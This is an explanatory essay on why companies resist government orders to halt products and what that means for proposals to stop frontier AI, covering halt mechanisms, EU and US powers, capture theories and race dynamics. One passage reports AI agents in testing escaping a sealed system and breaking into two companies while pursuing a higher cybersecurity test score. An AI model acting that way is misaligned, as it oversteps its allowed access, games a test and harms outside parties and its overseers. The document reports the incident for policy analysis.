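# Why companies resist being made to stop a product, and what that means for stopping AI

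## What stopping a technology means, and which powers over AI exist or are proposed

When governments order companies to stop making or selling a product, the companies usually fight the order. They lobby legislators, sue, and argue in public that the product is safe or that losing it would do more harm than using it. Makers of leaded petrol and of refrigerants that thin the ozone layer did this in the twentieth century. In 2026, members of the US Congress proposed laws that would let officials halt the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and some of the people who build those systems asked for an agreed way to slow down. Whether anyone could carry out such a halt depends partly on how much power the companies have over the governments that would order it.

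A *halt* is a legal order or binding agreement that ends the development, sale or use of a product or class of products. A *restriction* limits how companies make, sell or use a product but lets them continue. For example, requiring speed limiters in lorries is a restriction, while ordering a model of lorry off the road is a halt. A company can often pass the cost of a restriction on to its customers, but a halt may leave it with nothing to sell.

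### Ways of stopping a product

A ban ends a product with no date for its return, as when the United States banned the sale of leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. A *moratorium* is a halt that lasts until a set date or until a stated condition is met. Moratoriums can last for decades. The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling pending a review of whale stocks, and the suspension still stands.

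Under *pre-market approval*, a company may not sell a product until a public body has approved it, so the body can stop the product by withholding approval. The US Food and Drug Administration did this from 1960 with thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects, when its reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence of safety. The company has the burden of proof, and delay alone keeps the product off the market, whereas officials who want to ban a product already on sale must assemble a case and defend it.

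Regulators can also act against the firm. In 2004 Britain's medicines regulator suspended Chiron's licence to make flu vaccine at its Liverpool plant because of contamination there, and the United States lost about half of the vaccine it had expected for that winter. A recall covers goods that customers already own, such as the tens of millions of Takata airbag inflators that US carmakers had to replace because some exploded. A judge can issue an *injunction*, an order to do or stop doing something, before deciding a case. A copyright injunction led Napster to shut down its music-sharing service in 2001.

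Companies sometimes withdraw a product voluntarily. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. A voluntary withdrawal is not a halt in the legal sense, because the company remains free to reverse it.

### One product, one use, or the next model

Developers build an AI model by *training* it, which takes large amounts of computing. Running the finished model to answer requests is called *inference*. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An order to stop "AI" could apply to a single model on sale, a particular use of models, or the training of better ones, and the number of people who would have to obey differs enormously between these cases.

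Stopping a single AI product may require only one company to act. If a model runs only on computers that the developer owns or rents, the developer can end public access by switching it off. This no longer works once the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), because there are then copies on machines around the world that an order to the developer will not remove.

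A ban on one use of AI applies to customers as well as developers. Since February 2025, the European Union has prohibited AI systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety purposes. Employers and software vendors must follow this rule, but the underlying model remains legal for other tasks.

Stopping the training of more capable models is the most demanding kind of stop and involves the most people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for doing so. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) as a threat to human survival. The treaty would prohibit training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations in total,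 require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The upper limit is low. By the paper's figures, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations.

To enforce those limits, governments would have to find the world's existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and let inspectors check whether chips in large data centres are running old models or training new ones. Anyone whose chips had more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict some research, because better algorithms can make AI more capable without more computing power. It would therefore bind AI developers, chipmakers, data-centre owners and individual scientists in every country that could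 host a project. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and that it would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Existing AI would stay in use, so their proposal is not a general ban on AI.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

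Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the summer's events. In April the developer Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos, a model it had not released, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Then on 21 July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that agents it was testing had got out of a sealed test system and onto the internet. They had broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and Modal Labs. The agents did this without being told to, while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. The Framework Podcast (2026), a policy newsletter, identified the OpenAI model as GPT-5.6 Sol.

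Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", that urged Washington to back an international framework able to slow development. Legislators now had a case that earlier debates about AI risk had lacked, in which a model did real damage to outsiders while its developer was still testing it. Because the break-in happened during a test, it also exposed a gap in any rule that applies only when a product goes on sale.

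### The European Commission's powers

The European Union already has a law that includes a power to stop AI models. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts general-purpose models under the supervision of the European Commission, the EU's executive, whose enforcement powers over them took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents from a provider and evaluate a model itself, with access to source code if necessary. It can then ask the provider to correct a breach or reduce a serious risk, or even to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

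The Act uses the word "request", but a provider that doesn't comply can be fined. Article 101 caps the fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with €50 billion in turnover would risk a fine of up to €1.5 billion.

These powers apply to the European market. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on sale or into service, so the Commission has no clear authority to stop a training run, and its authority over an incident like the one in July is debatable. A developer could also respond to an order by leaving Europe and selling the same model elsewhere.

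### What the United States does without a statute

No US statute sets up a comparable system, but the Trump administration has kept models from the public through export controls and pressure. An executive order in June 2026 directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that the order does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance.

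In practice, the administration went further than the text. The same month, it applied export controls, the rules on sending sensitive technology abroad, to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced them out of public access. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank close to the Democrats, describes the result in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and objects that Congress never explicitly authorised it. The description fits both episodes well, but it is harder to judge how far the system extends, because the White House finalised its framework in August and had still not published it by mid-October. At that point, Conner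 noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered.

The administration has a separate, nonbinding accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). On 3 December the two sides set their first deadlines under it, including one at the end of the month for hiring outside safety auditors (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). These auditors can report a danger, but the accord gives nobody the legal power to stop a model.

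### The bills in Congress

Several bills would create a legal power to stop AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The three bills differ in when the government could step in and how much it would have to prove.

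The FRONTIER Act, from the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its July version would give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, renewable only after a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The penalty for defying an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day.

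The July text defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. Accounts of the Hugging Face break-in describe no harm on that scale, so to suspend the model the Secretary would have had to argue that it could do far worse. Without such a finding, the company would still have decided whether to release the model, and ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, criticised the bill for this. The July version would also have replaced state rules on catastrophic AI risk with national law, which is called *preemption*. The revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws.

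Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would create a licensing system in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Because this is full pre-market approval, the government would not have to show an emergency to keep a model off the market. Independent verification organisations, not the government, would do the testing, as they would under FRONTIER.

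The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest of the three bills to controlling the training of more capable models. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The department's AI testing centre could also limit how fast capabilities grow, or the computing and other inputs that go into frontier models. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people. Emergency orders would be available almost at once, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. The sponsors include one Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah. In Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety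 Legislation* (2026), she describes the bill as having companies show "they've done their homework" before wide release.

All three leave AI development legal until an official intervenes. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September, would instead permanently prohibit superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Its effect would depend largely on how it defined superintelligence. Nobody sells a product under that name, so a narrow definition might take nothing off the market, while a broad one could cover models already on sale.

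A narrower proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced the bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

None of these proposals is law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced. Democrats will control both houses in the next Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That is enough to set the agenda, but short of the 60 Senate votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster, and well short of the two-thirds of each house needed to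 override a presidential veto.

### Four explanations of resistance

There are four possible explanations for why companies resist powers like these and why they might succeed. The first is that they are protecting their profits and can do so because of *regulatory capture*, in which public rules or regulators serve the regulated industry over the public. The second is competition. A developer that stops while its rivals carry on loses its place without making anyone much safer, so each has a strong reason not to stop alone. The third is that resistance is often justified, because some bans rest on weak evidence or destroy more value than they protect. The fourth is that governments need the industry's investment, jobs and technology, which gives it *structural power*, the influence a business has whether or not it lobbies.

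## The view that companies resist to protect profits and have captured their regulators

Lost income is enough reason for a company to fight a halt, but it does not explain how a few companies could defeat a government. Critics of the AI industry attribute that power to regulatory capture, which they say has already led officials to weaken, delay or not enforce rules.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They first contrast what the public wants with what governments have done. They cite a British survey in which 72% of respondents said they would need stronger regulation to feel comfortable with AI, yet Britain's government delayed its AI bill. The European Commission took up the industry's call to "simplify" the AI Act before all of it applied. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models grew weaker with each draft, until its human-rights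 protections were optional. Some officials also had personal ties to the industry. Cédric O, once France's secretary of state for digital affairs, became a shareholder in the French developer Mistral and an adviser to it. Birhane and colleagues regard governments as the industry's partners, and they want policymakers to treat regulatory capture as an emergency.

Campaign groups make the same charge more bluntly. In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, helped launch a "People's AI Action Plan" with labour, consumer and civil-society groups. They accused Big Tech interests of writing the White House's AI plan to promote AI that is "used on us, not by us". Public Citizen, a US consumer advocacy group, has compiled hundreds of cases of alleged corporate wrongdoing in which the Trump administration halted or dropped enforcement.

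If these critics are right, a new legal power to halt AI would achieve little by itself, because the officials who held it would be too close to the companies to use it.

### Olson's argument: why small groups organise and large ones do not

The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic explanation of how a few companies can defeat a much larger public. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that a shared interest does not by itself lead people to act together, as social scientists had commonly assumed it would. When a group wins a law it wanted, every member benefits, including those who did nothing to help. Each member therefore has a reason to leave the work to the others, and that reason grows stronger as the group gets larger.

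Suppose a proposed safety rule would cost each of ten firms $1 billion and would be worth $200 to each of 100 million people. The firms would lose $10 billion and the public would gain $20 billion, for a net gain of $10 billion. Suppose also that either side can shift the rule's chance of passing by 20 percentage points by spending $100 million on campaigning.

A single firm that spends $100 million against the rule reduces its expected loss by 20% of $1 billion, or $200 million. It doubles its money even if the other nine firms contribute nothing. Olson calls a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough to pay for the whole effort.

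If the same $100 million moved the odds by only 5 points, it would save a firm $50 million, so a firm acting alone would not spend it. If ten firms split the bill, each would pay $10 million to save $50 million. They would need an agreement, but ten firms are few enough to negotiate one and to notice if any of them failed to pay. Olson calls this an "intermediate" group, which may or may not organise.

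The public could match the original $100 million if everyone gave one dollar. If $100 million changes the rule's chance of passing by 20 percentage points, each dollar would raise it by two in a billion. That is worth $40 to the public as a whole, but only 0.00004 cents to the person who gave the dollar. Anyone who keeps the dollar will get the same protection if the rule passes, and nobody will notice the missing dollar. Somebody would also have to pay to reach all 100 million people. So only the firms campaign, although the public has twice as much at stake.

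Olson calls such a large group "latent" because it can act only if something rewards or compels its members individually. American farmers, for example, joined the Farm Bureau partly because government-funded agricultural advisers served members first. Its membership fell from 466,000 in 1921 to 163,000 in 1933, while the bureau was winning laws that farmers liked. Olson attributes the fall to an agreement that limited how much the advisers could work exclusively for the bureau and its members.

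Frontier AI fits the theory well. Only six companies are part of the White House's safety accord, and each has billions of dollars at stake. Nearly everyone might benefit from a halt, but people would find their own gain hard to estimate because it is largely a lower chance of accidents that may never happen.

But Olson did not think that business always wins. Particular industries had obtained tariffs and tax loopholes, he observed, while American business as a whole had failed to stop welfare legislation and progressive taxation. On questions that divide a nation, an industry faces trade unions and other large organisations. Voting also takes so little effort that people who would never donate to a cause will still vote for it. By this reasoning, AI companies should do best on obscure matters, such as the wording of an exemption, and worse on a halt with high *salience*, meaning one that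 voters follow closely. But a halt would threaten far more of their income than an ordinary rule, so they would spend more to defeat it.

### Stigler's theory: what industries want from the state

Olson's theory explains which groups organise. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that an organised industry seeks a share in the state's power to coerce, which no private firm has. It can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back rival products or fix prices. Stigler thought that an industry with enough influence would usually choose protection from newcomers over cash subsidies, because subsidies attract new firms that take a share of them. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then controlled entry to the US airline industry, had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

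Stigler argued that politicians grant these favours because parties need votes and resources, and industries can supply both. If a legislator refuses ten large industries, all ten will work to elect someone else. The voters who pay for the favours are unlikely to defend the legislator, because each favour costs a voter little and learning about it would take more time than the savings are worth. Stigler therefore concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit.

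He tested the idea on the weight limits that US states set for lorries in the early 1930s, when road haulage was starting to take business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a lorry carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, and so did not compete with the railway, but only half as much if it linked two or more stations. Across the country, limits were looser where farmers owned many lorries, where the railways specialised in long hauls that lorries could not easily take over, and where the roads were better. These factors explained about half of the variation between states in limits for four-wheel lorries, but only a quarter for six-wheel ones. A second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and architects, gave weaker results.

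Stigler's article is closely identified with regulatory capture, but he never used that phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. An anniversary essay in ProMarket, an online magazine, lists his "as a rule" sentence as the first example of his overclaiming. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises a milder version of the argument by the economist Sam Peltzman. He accepts that rules may do good on balance, but points out that large firms can bear the cost of complying far better than small ones. An established company can prove that a new drug is safe and effective more easily than a small innovator can, and the US banking reforms of 2010 drove many smaller banks out of the market.

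Stigler's theory explains resistance to a halt imperfectly, because the firms he describes mostly want regulation. He recognised that some rules, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, hurt the industry they govern, but he treated them as exceptions, and a halt would be an extreme one. His theory applies better to a licensing system like the one in the MONITOR Act, which large developers might come to welcome if it kept out smaller rivals.

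Not everyone who believes in capture wants stronger AI laws. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) cites both Olson and Stigler to argue against laws written specially for AI. He argues that Big Tech, as the best-organised interest in the field, will shape any such law, and that society would do better to rely on general rules about harm, fraud and contracts. This is a serious objection to an elaborate licensing scheme. It has less force against a short, flat ban, which would give companies fewer clauses to shape in their favour, although they could still lobby for exemptions.

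### The evidence of capture in AI policy

Both theories predict that the AI industry will have a lot of influence. It is harder to tell whether the industry has captured its regulators, because much of their contact happens in private and people disagree about what the public interest requires.

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and policy experts in January and February 2024. None of the interviewees then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. The paper defines capture as industry influence bringing about a policy that goes against the public interest. Under this definition, lobbying for a good law is not capture, and neither is lobbying unsuccessfully for a bad one.

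Interviewees in 15 of the 17 interviews pointed to agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and remedies policymakers consider. For instance, companies told officials that regulation would make America lose an arms race with China. Interviewees in 13 interviews brought up direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners. Those in ten brought up influence over academics, who often depend on companies for money and computing power. Those in nine brought up control of information, as when OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Interviewees in only four interviews identified donations and gifts as an important channel at that time, although Public Citizen had counted 85% of Washington's AI lobbyists in 2023 as working for industry.

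Most of these experts feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed the danger that Stigler's theory suggests, that companies would use regulation against competitors. One of the three thought it irrelevant in an industry where a training run could already cost a billion dollars. Most did not believe that the companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about how much influence they had. The interviews predate nearly all of the bills and orders of 2026, so this judgment may be out of date. The experts could also notice a channel of influence, such as a dinner, without knowing whether it changed a vote.

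Birhane and colleagues looked for regulatory capture in news reports about AI regulation. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss the reports, and the team drew on these discussions and earlier research to list 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories.

| Category | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying, private meetings, political contributions |
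| Conflicting involvement | 3 | Officials moving to or from industry, or owning a stake in it |
| Market influence | 4 | Industry-run standard setting, recruiting small firms to oppose a rule |
| Elusion of law | 6 | Disregarding or misreading laws, retaliating against whistleblowers |
| Discourse and epistemic influence | 10 | Funding research, hype, playing down harms |

The team then applied the list to 100 news articles. Seventy-five were Reuters reports from three periods around the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, between October 2023 and March 2025. The other 25 came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The team found 249 instances of the mechanisms, and only 11 articles contained none. Attempts to shape public debate and knowledge were the most common kind, followed by getting around antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour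 laws.

About half of the articles also made an argument that, in the team's view, served to justify capture. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16% of articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15%. Appeals to the national interest, such as warnings about losing "the AI race", came third, and appeals to competitiveness came fourth, at 12%.

These totals depend heavily on the quarter of the articles that researchers had collected by hand because they were about regulation and capture. Lobbying appeared in 40% of those articles but in only 3% of the Reuters ones. For officials moving between government and industry, the figures were 24% and 5%. The Reuters articles better represent ordinary news coverage, and they suggest that direct influence is much less common. But they may understate it, since successful lobbying rarely makes the news.

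Labelling the articles took a lot of judgement. Two members of the team read each of the 100 articles separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, had at least one in common for another 44, and had none in common for the other 35. They discussed their differences and discarded labels they could not agree on. This is a recognised way to handle difficult material, but a different pair of readers could easily have reached a total well above or below 249.

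A larger problem is that the study counts attempts whether or not they worked. A meeting between a company and a minister counts even if the minister was not persuaded, and so does a company's breach of copyright law. Many of the 249 instances would therefore fail Wei and colleagues' stricter test. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and that their results cannot show whether any of the mechanisms changed a regulation. Their evidence establishes that companies use a wide range of methods, but it gives much weaker support to their call for an emergency response.

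Still, in eight of the articles, the appeal to competitiveness appeared together with a government adopting the industry's framing of the issue, which may be a sign of capture. But a minister who calls AI vital to growth may have got the idea from a lobbyist or reached it independently, and a newspaper report will seldom show which.

### When a demand for evidence serves delay

One argument against regulating AI is that legislators should wait for better evidence of harm. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the risks of advanced models, in 2024, he said that the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence and science. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that this demand for evidence sounds reasonable but can become a way of never acting.

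Their first reason is that the companies control much of the evidence. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on what went wrong. Companies also employ or fund many of the researchers who study AI. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and there is no data on an unprecedented disaster until it happens. Casper and colleagues recall that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth, and that this record helped engineers disregard warnings.

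The second reason is historical. Casper and colleagues describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries followed in the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. The industries sponsored doubt about the science, then cited that doubt as grounds for waiting. Casper and colleagues see a warning sign in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors. The article did not disclose that five of the seventeen had ties to companies that regulation might affect. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research.

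An undisclosed interest is a good reason to read an argument carefully, but it does not make the argument false or its authors insincere. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as part of one camp. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton researchers who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, object that there is no past data for calibrating estimates of catastrophic risk from AI. Dickinson doubts that any regulator could gather enough information to govern such a fast-moving technology well. Someone with no stake in the industry could hold either position.

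Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They concede that ignorance about the risks can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them and the United States one.

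Developers may object that paperwork is a burden, or that the information it produces will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that leading developers had already promised some of the most demanding items, such as risk assessments. They add that if the information led legislators to pass stricter rules, that would be evidence-based policy.

A halt is about as substantive as regulation can be, so by this reasoning a company may fairly ask for strong evidence before accepting one. It has much less excuse for opposing incident reports or outside assessments, which cost little by comparison and could supply that evidence. Its position on those measures is therefore a better sign of its sincerity than its position on a halt. Bommasani and his co-authors do fairly well by this test. They called for model evaluations, incident reporting and a registry, although they did not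 specify what role regulators should have in them.

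## The view that companies resist because none can stop alone

On this view, even an honest and well-meaning company would resist a halt. Its leaders may think the product is dangerous, but the company would lose customers and researchers to any rival that carried on.

Companies lose a lead in frontier AI quickly. Google's Gemini 3 outperformed every rival model in late 2025, and OpenAI declared a "code red" in response. Fortune (2026) reported that by August 2026 Google's models could not compete with the best American models on tests of intelligence and coding, and that even some open Chinese models were ahead. Google had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June but missed that date and another in July. Google fell behind while trying to stay ahead, so a company that chose to stop could expect to do worse.

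### Why two companies might both continue

Suppose companies A and B must each decide whether to stop developing better models. If both stop, they keep selling their existing models and each makes $40 billion. If both continue, each makes $50 billion. If only one continues, it takes most of the market and makes $80 billion, while the other makes $10 billion.

Continuing also creates a risk of accidents that would hurt both companies, through lawsuits, lost customers or worse. Suppose the expected cost to each company is $20 billion if one of them continues and $30 billion if both do. A then does better by continuing, whatever B does. If B stops, A makes $60 billion by continuing and $40 billion by stopping. If B continues, A makes $20 billion by continuing and loses $10 billion by stopping. B faces the same choice, so both continue and make $20 billion each, although each would make $40 billion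 if both stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is what Axios called the AI companies' situation.

Now suppose accidents are more serious, and the expected cost to each company is $50 billion if one continues and $60 billion if both do. The profits before accidents stay the same.

| Choices | Prisoner's dilemma: A, B ($bn) | With costlier accidents: A, B ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 40, 40 | 40, 40 |
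| A continues, B stops | 60, −10 | 30, −40 |
| A stops, B continues | −10, 60 | −40, 30 |
| Both continue | 20, 20 | −10, −10 |

If accidents cost more, A would rather stop if B stops, because it gets $40 billion instead of $30 billion. But if B continues, A would rather continue and lose $10 billion than stop and lose $40 billion. Each company would therefore stop if it were sure that the other would. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, though any of them could leave to chase a hare.

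A does better on average by stopping if it thinks the chance that B will stop is above 75%. At 60%, stopping is worth $8 billion to A on average and continuing is worth $14 billion. At 90%, stopping is worth $32 billion and continuing $26 billion. Verification can therefore be enough in a stag hunt, because A has no reason to cheat if inspectors can show it that B's data centres have stopped training new models.

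In the prisoner's dilemma, A would continue even if it were certain that B had stopped, so someone has to punish it for continuing. With a penalty of more than $20 billion, stopping would be A's best choice if B stopped too. With a penalty of more than $30 billion, it would be A's best choice even if B continued. Inspectors would still have to catch cheating, but inspection alone would achieve nothing. If the companies faced this choice repeatedly, B could threaten to restart as soon as it caught A cheating, though the threat would be weak if a few months' lead could decide the race.

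In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith argues that people are too quick to assume that AI is a prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity. His example has two countries racing to build superintelligence. One of them puts the risk of human extinction at 50% if it gets there first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is racing, the country has a strong reason to race too. But if the rival holds back, racing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, and winning may not be worth that. Carlsmith adds that pessimism can then be self-fulfilling, because each side races if it assumes the other will. He also recognises that someone who thinks the danger is imaginary may race regardless and may not want an agreement.

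Whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on how much harm they expect and how much of it they would bear. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, in September put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A company whose leaders believed that would have good reason to stop if its rivals did. But in a disaster short of extinction, a company can lose no more than it is worth, and other people bear the rest of the damage. So the companies could be in a prisoner's dilemma even when the public would gain enormously from a stop.

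### "Pacing the Frontier"

Many people inside the industry say they are in such a trap. When "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, it had 1,134 signatories. A copy of the list posted online that day (akrolsmir, 2026) shows 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A few days later, Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324.

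The signers were a small minority of the companies' staff. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a count from the first evening of about 10% of staff at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Senior researchers were much more likely to sign than staff overall. Hardly anyone from SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, appeared to have signed.

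The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were worried that AI systems would soon do most AI research, and that capabilities would then improve faster than people could understand or control them. They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately, and did not say what the tools should be or who should decide when to use them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

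The signatories also disagreed. Danny Sawyer of Google wrote that slowing AI deliberately could do more harm than good, but that a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Doing so could be legally risky because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. Signatories Geoff Penington of OpenAI and Stephanie Chan of Google named antitrust as an obstacle.

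The comments support the competition explanation most directly when signatories describe their own work. Jon Wolverton, a Google engineer, wrote that competition seemed to be constraining all the AI labs to minimise their work on catastrophic risks. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said that safety teams had to sprint every few months to prevent new risks. Both chose to sign, so their accounts don't show how common the experience is. But employees have little to gain by saying publicly that their employer is cutting corners.

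Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the statement. OpenAI said that the world might need to slow frontier development in the future, and Axios reported that the company helped shape the wording. Accounts of the launch mention no official endorsement from Google or Meta, though senior people at both signed. Meta's leaders were divided. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* reports that on the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

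### What Altman, Amodei and Hassabis have said

Sam Altman told reporters that he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow AI development, and that slowing down as models became more capable was "in everyone's interest". He said on a podcast that society might need the time to protect itself against new capabilities.

Anthropic had gone further on 4 June, when it called for a global mechanism to slow or pause frontier development. Its co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro wrote that the leading developers would need to be able to verify that their rivals had stopped. Without such a mechanism, they warned, a slowdown could let the "least cautious" developers catch up (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Amodei wants mandatory safety testing and an agency able to block unsafe models. But in February his company revised its safety policy and dropped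 a commitment to halt its own development if its safeguards fell behind its models.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, described the industry in July as locked in an "extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race". In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposed a standards body overseen by the US government and funded mostly by the industry. It would test frontier models before release and could coordinate a slowdown among their developers if the situation became serious enough. He told Axios that the heads of the other major labs broadly agreed with him (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

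All three men want a way to slow everyone down, but none of these statements commits a company to going first. Someone in a stag hunt would say the same, but someone in a prisoner's dilemma could easily say it too. Companies have taken smaller steps on their own. OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic kept Mythos from the public in April. Carlsmith calls using a lead in this way "burning a lead", and points out that it gives a company only as much extra time as it is ahead.

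### Investors, staff and directors

Executives who want to stop also face pressure from investors and employees. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing shortly before its June call for a pause, at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Investors who pay that price are betting on years of rapid growth. A listing would also let Anthropic pay scarce researchers in tradable shares and make it answer to shareholders every quarter, as Martin Cid Magazine notes. A halt would cut the value of those shares, and researchers might leave for a company still training models.

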